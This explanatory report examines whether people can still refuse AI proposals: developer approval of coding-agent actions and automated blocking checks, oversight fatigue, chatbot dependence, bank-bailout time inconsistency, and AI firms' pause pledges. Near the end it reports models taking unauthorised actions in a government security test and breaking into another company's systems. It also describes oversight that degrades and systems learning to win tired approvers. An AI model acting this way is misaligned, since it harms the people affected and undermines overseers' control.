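Those students lost no skill, since they hadn't yet acquired it. An employer's capacity to work without AI can shrink in the same way, even if every experienced developer stays as good as ever. If a team starts with ten developers who can all work unaided, and each year two of them leave and are replaced by people who have only ever worked with agents, four of the original ten are left after three years, but tests of individual developers would show no decline.

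Margondai and colleagues accept the long-standing finding that people relearn lost skills much faster than they first learned them, but they worry that the skill will be missing on the day somebody needs it. If a software company could retrain its developers to work without AI in two months, retraining would be a reasonable fallback if a supplier raised prices at the next renewal, but a poor one during a sudden outage.

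### What developers approve

Developers who never intend to give up AI can still refuse particular proposals from it. A coding agent may present a plan before it starts, and traditionally it also asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests but reject 39% of the plans.

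The same people using the same tool refuse plans about 13 times as often as they refuse requests to run a command. This is probably because a plan comes before the agent has done anything, so sending it back takes a minute or two and produces a new draft. A plan also describes the work in words a developer can judge. A request to run a command interrupts work already under way, and most such commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate for these requests could be roughly what careful people would produce.

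To test whether people would refuse a request they should not approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. Adding human approval would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a very small gain for interrupting someone dozens of times a day.

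Anthropic had reason to welcome these results, because it wanted to make auto mode the default, which it did in August, and it says that customers who use it finish about 25% more code changes. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could wipe out their own company's database. Still, Willison, who has no stake in the product, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but he points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

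A separate experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues cite, suggests the same conclusion. 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. People who wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do blocked even less than people who approved actions one at a time, so deciding at a calmer moment doesn't automatically improve the decision.

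By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn tool-makers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only show that the user was tired. A rule set up by a tired user keeps approving commands for months.

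### From approving to interrupting

A more hopeful interpretation is that developers still refuse the AI's work, but at more useful moments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users interrupted it in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the share of sessions in which users approved every action automatically also rose with experience, from about 20% to more than 40%. Anthropic concludes that beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

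A sensible manager treats a colleague who has earned some trust in the same way. The pattern may also partly reflect who stays, since people who found the agent unnerving would have been less likely to reach their 750th session. Many interruptions have little to do with refusing anything. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing information or corrected the agent. In another 17%, they stepped in because it was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in others they already had all the help they needed. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply information or a correction in about 3% of turns.

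An interruption also has to come in time. A developer who is watching can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file and undo the damage, but can't stop a deletion that has already finished. The longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted agent work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people watch a screen closely for that long. In war, a person may have only seconds to step in.

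Developers can also refuse at the end, when they review the finished code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of code changes for revision. This is the best evidence that refusal has changed form, because it shows people turning down more work, and spending longer on reviews, in their ordinary jobs at many companies. The extra reviewing is one reason the firms' output grew less than their developers' productivity.

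Salerno and colleagues cite a conflicting study by Gao and others, which found that code changes written partly by AI got fewer recorded comments and reviews than purely human ones, and that developers accepted them sooner. Both findings could be true if people give agents the easy changes and a firm's reviewers are busier overall because there are many more changes to review. Chen and Stratton's design handles this better because it follows each firm before and after adoption.

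However, code review cannot replace every other kind of refusal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces. An agent could send a password to an outside server and still produce flawless code. The paper adds that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about what they let it do.

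Developers still often refuse plans and code, and may be refusing more code than before, but they have mostly stopped refusing individual actions. An automated check now does that for many of them. The company that makes the agent also makes the check, so the developer relies on one supplier both to do the work and to block it. If Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user has had little recent practice at deciding, but may be less tired than someone who has been clicking through prompts all day.

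### Whether supervising AI makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people supervise agents, the less able they become to do it well. It builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves human operators to handle only the rare and difficult moments and takes away the routine practice that would have prepared them.

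Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. Companies use people's approvals to judge and train their systems. Tired supervisors approve confident, easily skimmed summaries more readily than long ones full of doubts. A system trained on those approvals would produce more confident summaries, which tired supervisors would approve even more readily.

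Mitchell and colleagues conflate two problems that need different remedies. The testers who refused 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later were bored or tired, and a night's sleep would presumably restore their refusal rate to 17%. A developer who can no longer follow the code needs months of practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and fewer but more important decisions, which would help with fatigue, and regular unaided work, which would help with skill.

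They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The distinction is fair, but the objection has some merit. Experienced users let the agent run and interrupt it more often, which looks like adaptation, as does the heavier reviewing that Chen and Stratton found.

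Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would directly protect an approver's ability to refuse. Developers could write down their own solution before seeing the agent's, so that they have an alternative and are less likely to accept the agent's version out of habit. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work, as Anthropic did with its testers, to see whether anyone catches them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people tend to dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

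METR's experience suggests that unaided practice will be the hardest to arrange. Developers avoided doing half their work without AI even when METR was paying them for it. An employer could require one day of work without AI each month, but it would lose some output, and the people it most needed to keep in practice might resent it most.

### Dependence in ordinary chatbot conversations

Most people who act on AI drafts are not programmers, and nobody reviews what they accept. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025 for three kinds of trouble: conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, those in which a person handed moral judgements to the AI, and those in which a person handed over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values.

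Language models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of problem and on four warning signs, including dependence on the AI. Someone who has trouble functioning without the AI counts as moderately dependent, and someone who can't get through the day without it counts as severely dependent.

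Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three problems, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. People who depended more on the AI were also more likely to have conversations with one of the three problems, though this doesn't show that dependence caused the problems.

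The cases about actions come closest to a person approving an AI's plan. In one cluster of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and seem to have sent them almost unchanged. They could have refused any of these drafts without losing anything. Some later regretted what they had sent and said it hadn't been them. The researchers found signs of this kind of actual harm, such as expressions of regret, in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million.

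That is probably too low, because people who regret a message don't usually go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rougher than they sound. The larger model came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale a random guess would do that at least half the time. Anthropic, where two of the four authors work, was studying its own product. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they could not track whether anyone became less able to write their own messages over months.

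Software development had one of the lowest rates of moderate or severe problems, under 1%, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. This rate barely measures whether programmers depend on AI, because the first model screened out purely technical conversations and the scale for actions counts technical help as no problem. Sharma and colleagues defend this choice by comparing such losses of skill to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once everyone has GPS. The comparison is reasonable in a study of people's values, but someone still needs the skill when the tool fails.

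The researchers also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. A supplier that relied on these ratings would see nothing to fix, and the users who gave them had little reason to start refusing AI-drafted plans.

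## Bank rescues from 2008 to 2023 and the promise to refuse

Unlike people who like a chatbot's drafts, governments have strong reasons to refuse when a failing bank needs a rescue. A rescue can cost public money, angers voters and encourages other banks to take risks. Governments often promise no more rescues, then rescue a large bank when it fails. The promise is time-inconsistent, because keeping it looks like a mistake once the bank is failing.

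### How a promise to refuse becomes empty

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people were sure the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would live somewhere else. But they know that once enough houses are there, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build on the flood plain and the government then builds the dams and levees.

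A government that makes the best decision available at each point can still end up with a town on a flood plain. By the time it decides whether to build levees, the houses are already there, so it ignores how the expectation of levees led people to build on the plain. Kydland and Prescott stress that such a government may weigh all the future effects of its decision correctly, so it isn't short-sighted. Their remedy is a rule that binds the government in advance. The strictest version, in the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, is "no flood relief, period", though a rule can also set out different responses to different floods.

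An approver of AI-drafted plans can have the same problem. Suppose she promises at the start always to refuse a certain kind of bad plan, and accepting one does 50 units of harm. In year one, refusing does only 30, because her staff can still do most of the work themselves, so she keeps her promise. By year five, they have lost the skill and refusing would do 80, so she accepts. If the harm from refusing rises evenly, it reaches 55 in year three, and from then on she no longer has reason to keep her promise.

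A proposer that can work this out will change its plans. In year one it has to keep the harm below 30 to get a plan accepted. By year five it can leave the harm at 50, or let it rise to almost 80. The approver may never have refused anything in the meantime, so the first sign of trouble could be worsening plans.

She could raise the cost of accepting, for example through a rule that adds 35 to it. Accepting would then cost 85 and she would refuse. She could also keep her staff in practice, so that refusing never costs as much as 50. Or she could refuse in year five to protect her reputation, even though refusing then costs 30 more than accepting. If her refusal persuades the proposer to cut the harm in later plans from 50 to 30, she gains 20 a year and recovers the loss within two years. This works only if the proposer believes she would refuse again. Promises by AI developers to pause development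 raise the same difficulty.

### Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG

In a bank rescue, a failing firm asks the government for money, and the government approves or refuses. If it refuses, the firm usually goes bankrupt within days or hours. US authorities faced this choice repeatedly in 2008.

| Date (2008) | Firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 March | Bear Stearns | The Federal Reserve (the Fed) lends $30 billion through JPMorgan, then agrees to lend $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy the firm |
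| 6–7 September | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The government takes control and promises up to $100 billion for each |
| 15 September | Lehman Brothers | The authorities lend nothing and Lehman files for bankruptcy |
| 16 September | AIG | The Fed lends $85 billion and the government gets a 79.9% stake |
| 25 September | Washington Mutual | Regulators close the bank and sell most of it to JPMorgan, without protecting its bondholders |
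| 29 September | Wachovia | Regulators agree to help Citigroup buy the bank |

Bear Stearns was the fifth-largest US securities firm, with more than $30 of debt for every dollar of its owners' money. After repeated bad news about its mortgage investments, clients withdrew so much money that the firm used up nearly all its cash in four days. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), it had contracts with about 5,000 other firms. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that its sudden failure could have caused chaos in several markets and cast doubt on similar companies.

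Six months later, Lehman was in much the same position. The Heritage Foundation's *Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy and the Financial Crisis* argues that after Bear Stearns, Lehman's managers, creditors and possible buyers naturally expected similar help. Barclays and Bank of America withdrew their bids when they could not get the protection against losses that JPMorgan had received. On this view, the first rescue made a private sale of Lehman harder, because no buyer wanted to bear risks the government might take on.

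The evidence is mixed on whether the government was keeping its word when it let Lehman fail. In September 2008 Bernanke said that investors had known about Lehman's troubles for months and had had time to protect themselves. In 2010 he testified that saving it would have meant breaking the law. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) sets this beside the economist Laurence Ball's finding that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan. Bernanke also said the authorities would have saved Lehman if Congress had already given them the money. If he was right, they refused mainly because they couldn't save it, and other banks could learn very little from that about whether the government would refuse a rescue it was able to make.

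Lehman's bankruptcy did more damage than officials had expected. A large money market fund that held almost $800 million of Lehman's debt could no longer repay investors in full, and people rushed to withdraw from similar funds. A day later AIG, an insurer with more than $1 trillion in assets, ran out of cash. It had issued four times as much short-term debt as Lehman and had insured banks against losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of investments. Bernanke said later that the Fed rescued AIG "very unhappily", because a second failure after Lehman's would have been a disaster.

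An approver who refuses for the sake of her reputation hopes that the next refusal will be easier. Here, any reputation for toughness that the government gained from its first refusal lasted about a day. That refusal also made the next one more damaging, because the firms had lent to each other and investors were already frightened.

The rescue terms were harsh for AIG's owners, but the Fed later arranged for AIG to pay more than twenty large financial institutions in full, about $80 billion in all. These institutions had chosen to rely on AIG's promises, and the rescue gave them no reason to be more careful next time.

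When Washington Mutual failed on 25 September 2008, its bondholders lost money, and the next day depositors and lenders pulled billions out of Wachovia. Officials later gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission different views on the cause of the withdrawals. Neel Kashkari of the Treasury called the treatment of Washington Mutual a mistake, while Sheila Bair, who ran the deposit insurer, thought its failure was "practically a nonevent".

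In 2008, FDIC chair Sheila Bair reluctantly agreed to help Citigroup buy Wachovia because regulators wanted a deal before markets opened on Monday. That Thursday, Wells Fargo offered seven times as much with no direct government help. A recent tax change had made Wachovia's losses more valuable to a buyer, and Bair said Wells Fargo's chairman told her this was a factor. Even so, refusing to help Citigroup, which looked terrible on Sunday night, might have led to a better offer within days.

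### Congress refuses for four days

Until late September 2008, most of the rescue money came from the Fed, which is not accountable to voters. *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2009) points out that elected politicians were about to take the blame for the economy without having had a say in the response. The Treasury then proposed a rescue and asked Congress to approve the money.

The U.S. Treasury sent its *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) to Congress on 20 September. It would have let the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, buy mortgage-related assets from US financial institutions on whatever terms he chose. He could have held up to $700 billion of them at any one time, so he could have sold some and bought more. His first report to Congress would have been due within three months of starting, and no court could have reviewed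 his decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* put the document at two and a half pages and the $700 billion at 5% of the country's annual output.

In the setter model, a proposer who thinks the approver cannot risk refusing would make a proposal like this. But unlike Oregon's voters, Congress could rewrite the plan. By 28 September negotiators had a much longer bill. Time (2008) reported that the 106-page draft generally required the Treasury to take a stake in the firms it helped and included a mortgage insurance programme House Republicans wanted.

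The House rejected this version the next day by 228 votes to 205, although the leaders of both parties supported it. Members who voted no most often cited public opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House rejects historic rescue as markets take a record dive*. As the noes pulled ahead, a Democratic leader walked around the chamber repeating, "The market is falling." The Dow Jones index closed down 7% and the broader S&P 500 closed down 8.8%, ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008) reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House Rejects Bailout Dow Plunges 777 Points* (2008) put the total loss at more than $1 trillion.

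This probably overstates what the refusal cost. The Dow had gained about 4% in a day when rumours of a rescue plan first reached Wall Street, so some of the later fall reversed gains that investors had made by betting on approval. Any refusal will look destructive when everyone expects the approver to agree. Wachovia was also collapsing on the morning of the vote. Share prices kept falling even after Congress approved the plan, and on the following Monday the Dow closed below 10,000 for the first time in four years.

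The House gained fairly little by rejecting the bill. To attract votes, the bill's supporters added a temporary increase in the limit on insured bank deposits, from $100,000 to $250,000, and a package of tax breaks. The Senate passed the new version on 1 October and the House on 3 October. The stakes in rescued firms and the mortgage insurance were already in the draft that the House rejected, so Congress had obtained them by amending the plan. An office that receives AI-drafted plans may therefore benefit more from the right to edit them than from the right to refuse them.

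Congress also kept a chance to refuse later. Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) explains that the law released $250 billion at once and $100 billion more when the president gave notice. The last $350 billion would follow unless Congress disapproved within 15 days of receiving the president's plan for it. The Senate voted in January 2009 not to block the release.

On 14 October, Paulson announced that the Treasury would buy $125 billion of shares in nine large banks instead of the bad mortgage assets he had told Congress about. The law was broad enough to allow this. Analysts generally agree that the share purchases and a new guarantee for bank debt calmed the credit markets, so the change was probably an improvement. But members of Congress had spent two weeks arguing about a plan that the Treasury largely dropped eleven days after they approved it.

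### Why banks take the same risks together

Bankers also think about when a government will refuse to rescue them. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, study banks that borrow for short periods to make long-term investments. This is profitable until lenders suddenly want their money back. The authorities can then help by cutting interest rates, but low rates affect the whole economy and can keep bad projects going. Much of that harm is the same however many banks are in trouble, so the authorities will cut rates only if enough of them are.

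Suppose there are ten similar banks. Each failure would cause 10 units of damage, and a rescue costs 45 units however many banks need it. If four banks are about to fail, the government lets them, because the damage would be only 40. Once a fifth is also about to fail, the damage would be 50, so the government rescues all five.

A bank with nine careful rivals should be careful too, because nobody will save it if it fails alone. If its rivals are reckless, it can count on a rescue, and being careful only reduces its profit. Widespread caution and widespread recklessness can both last, but a few banks that take risks by mistake can be enough to make the rest reckless. Farhi and Tirole find that banks in their model will even choose investments that fail at the same time as everyone else's, whereas ordinary financial theory predicts that a firm would rather have its losses when others are doing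 well.

Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in this model, because twenty small banks that all make the same bet are as hard to refuse as ten larger ones. Farhi and Tirole would instead limit short-term borrowing, especially at the banks that the authorities would be most tempted to save. Like a ban on building houses on a flood plain, this limit acts before anyone needs rescuing.

Expecting help does not always make banks reckless. Zaretski's *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts* (2025) models banks whose owners might run off with some of the assets. Promising future payments to every bank that survives gives owners more reason to stay in business, so depositors can trust the banks more and crises become rarer. These payments don't reward an individual bank for failing, which is probably the main reason the result differs from Farhi and Tirole's.

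Organisations that rely on the same AI system could be in a similar position to the ten banks. If a health regulator found a serious fault in a system that plans rotas for two of a region's forty hospitals, it could order them to switch it off, and neighbouring hospitals could lend them staff. If all forty used the system, none would have staff to spare, and the regulator might have to let them keep using it despite the fault.

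Hospitals presumably choose a popular system because it works well and their neighbours like it, not in order to be hard to refuse. But the choice also protects managers, who will be blamed if they pick an unusual system and it fails, but will get emergency help if their system fails along with everybody else's.

A rule similar to Farhi and Tirole's would limit how many hospitals in a region could depend on the same model, or require each hospital to show that it could operate for a week without the model.

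### Living wills and bail-in

After 2008, regulators tried to make refusing a rescue less damaging, instead of relying on future officials to have the courage to refuse. In terms of the approver's numbers, they wanted to reduce the 80 to below 50.

Large banks must now write resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how the authorities could wind them up without a panic. The largest must also hold extra capital, known as a surcharge, which makes failure less likely but does little to help an official decide what to do once a bank has failed.

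Bail-in helps more at that point because it makes investors pay for the rescue. Suppose a bank has loans worth 100. It owes depositors 80 and bondholders 12, which leaves 8 for its shareholders. If it loses 12 on its loans, it has 88 left and owes 92. The regulator wipes out the shareholders and turns the bonds into new shares. The bank still has 88 but now owes only the 80 in deposits, so it can open on Monday with its former bondholders as owners.

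The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, evaluated these reforms in 2021. It found that the largest banks had become stronger and easier to wind up, and that investors seemed to take the risk of losses more seriously. It also found that obstacles remained and that some governments still supported failing banks. None of the very largest banks had failed since the reforms, so the evaluation could not show what officials would do if one did.

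In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw far more the next morning. More than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, which dated from a 2008 law and amounted to a promise not to rescue large depositors. The authorities closed the bank on Friday, but on Sunday they broke that promise and announced that every depositor would be repaid in full. The government still refused to rescue shareholders and some bondholders, who lost their money.

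Silicon Valley Bank was too small for the strictest rules, so its failure did not test bail-in. Credit Suisse was a much better test, since it was one of about thirty banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system. It had a resolution plan and plenty of bonds that the Swiss authorities could have turned into shares. On 19 March 2023 they instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with large public guarantees. The Swiss finance minister said afterwards that following the plan could have set off an international financial crisis.

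The reforms still made some difference. The Swiss regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, and within months UBS gave up the government's guarantee against losses without having used it. Shareholders normally lose their money first, but they received about 3 billion francs while these bondholders got nothing. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that cancelling the bonds had been unlawful, and the regulator appealed. Investors who expect to recover their losses in court have less reason to be careful.

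The Swiss officials had a plan that the experts thought workable, but they did not want to be the first to try it on a bank that size. A written exit plan for an AI planner, like the ones EU rules now require banks to have for their technology suppliers, could go unused for the same reason. People are more likely to use a fallback that they have used before. Switzerland now has one very large bank instead of two, so refusing to rescue UBS would be even harder.

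### AI companies and the argument about a backstop

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to finance AI chips and data centres. Within hours she said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised there would be no federal bailout. He said that the United States had at least five major AI companies and that others would replace any that failed.

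Sacks's promise was easy to make, because no AI company was asking for a rescue at the time. His argument about replacements is stronger. The Pentagon tested part of it in 2026, when it took about seven months to replace Claude with other companies' models. If one supplier went bankrupt, its customers could probably switch to other models too, although they might have much less time. A buyer could also take over the failed company's models and keep them running, as JPMorgan kept Washington Mutual's branches open. Customers could then keep using the same models to draft their plans, even if the failed company's owners lost everything.

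The argument is weaker if several AI companies get into trouble at once. They buy similar chips, build similar data centres and depend on investors with similar hopes, so a loss of confidence in one could easily spread to the rest. As with Farhi and Tirole's banks, the government could refuse to rescue any one of them but perhaps not all five.

A company could also need help because its AI had caused a disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that governments can't credibly promise to withhold help if the disaster is big enough and the industry seems essential to the economy or national security. He thinks AI already poses a risk of disasters that big, because experts cannot yet rule out catastrophes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. He also thinks the industry is increasingly likely to seem essential. A company that expects help has less reason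 to spend money on safety.

Governments can help a company in ways that don't look like a bailout. Trout counts as help emergency services that clean up after the company, payments to victims, and cheap loans or government contracts that help it recover. Shortly before Friar's remark, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. This was an ordinary subsidy request, which a government can grant without deciding to rescue anyone.

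Trout would require the leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a company they own together, so that they would pay for risk in advance and check on each other. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He also gives two reasons to doubt that the government would rescue AI companies. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible seem to have received only limited public help. A disaster might also turn the public against AI, and the government would then be more likely to punish the industry than to save it.

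Rescuing a supplier is a separate decision from accepting its system's plans. A government could rescue an AI company, and a hospital manager could still reject a rota that the company's system drafted. The manager could also be unable to reject a rota from a small supplier that no government would save. But if the hospital expects the government to keep its supplier in business whatever happens, it has one less reason to keep its own planners, and without them the manager will find it harder to reject a rota.

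## Promises to pause AI development and what became of them

Several AI companies have promised to stop training stronger models if they cannot make them safe. A company that keeps this promise gives up its next model and relies on the ones it already has. Companies lose little by making the promise while dangerous models seem years away. Keeping it becomes harder once such a model is close and rivals are still training theirs, much as a government finds it harder to keep a promise not to rescue banks once a large one is failing.

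### What the companies promised

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the safeguards in place in time (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

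Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more, so the pledge was vaguest about the models most likely to require a pause.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all three companies joined 13 others in making a safety commitment. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that each company had promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a model's risks below an intolerable level. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu among the other companies.

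According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds. Without shared thresholds, a company could keep its promise by raising the level of risk it was willing to tolerate.

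### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic first had to apply its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It says it did not need to pause because it could do this at reasonable cost. But that same month, it relaxed the level's security standard, which had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state from the threats it covered, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

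Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers it had in mind at this level did not depend on such thefts. It may well be right. But a company that can relax a standard in the month it has to meet it will probably find good reasons to do so more often than an outsider would.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that version on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

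The main reason it gives is competition. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic also said its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable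 state hackers.

Anthropic could have nominally kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this because it would have violated the spirit of the policy, and openly dropping the pledge was surely better.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member compared the old rule to being tied to the mast. Odysseus could not untie himself in the *Odyssey*, but Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever it wanted to. Its list of versions shows that by May 2026 it had published eight in 32 months.

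Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Anthropic did say in 2023 that the policy would evolve, but readers would naturally have expected the details to change, not the part that Anthropic itself had singled out.

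Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, for as long as its lead lasts. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. It does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when it would lose the most by pausing.

### Pauses without a pledge

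About six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had paused some training anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. This followed two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. *(OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test.)*

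Before Anthropic's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Some people in the industry attributed the pauses to the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that companies may have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than case-by-case decisions.

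Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents might do.

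On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

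The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much time the 42-day delay would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later in the model, an estimate Lifland considers slightly too low. Even so, the delay seems to postpone the danger by only about a twentieth of its own length, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

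Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next. The forecasting model predicts that continuing this wait while AI sped up AI development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait probably has more effect because it repeats with every new model.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can take away much of one company's lead without gaining the world much time. But some readers doubted that Anthropic lost even that much. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one wondered whether the company would have used its computing power on later stages of training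 at that point anyway, but another thought that an employee would expose such a pretence.

Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervision works because governments can impose serious penalties. Evaluators could tell the public that Anthropic had broken a promise to wait 14 days, but they could not make the company wait.

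### Why the pledge did not last

Time inconsistency explains part of this history. Promising to pause was attractive to Anthropic in 2023 because it encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies and pushed Anthropic's own staff to build safeguards. By 2026 those benefits had largely arrived, while most of the burden of keeping the promise was still to come. A company in that position has a reason to drop the promise even if nothing unexpected has happened.

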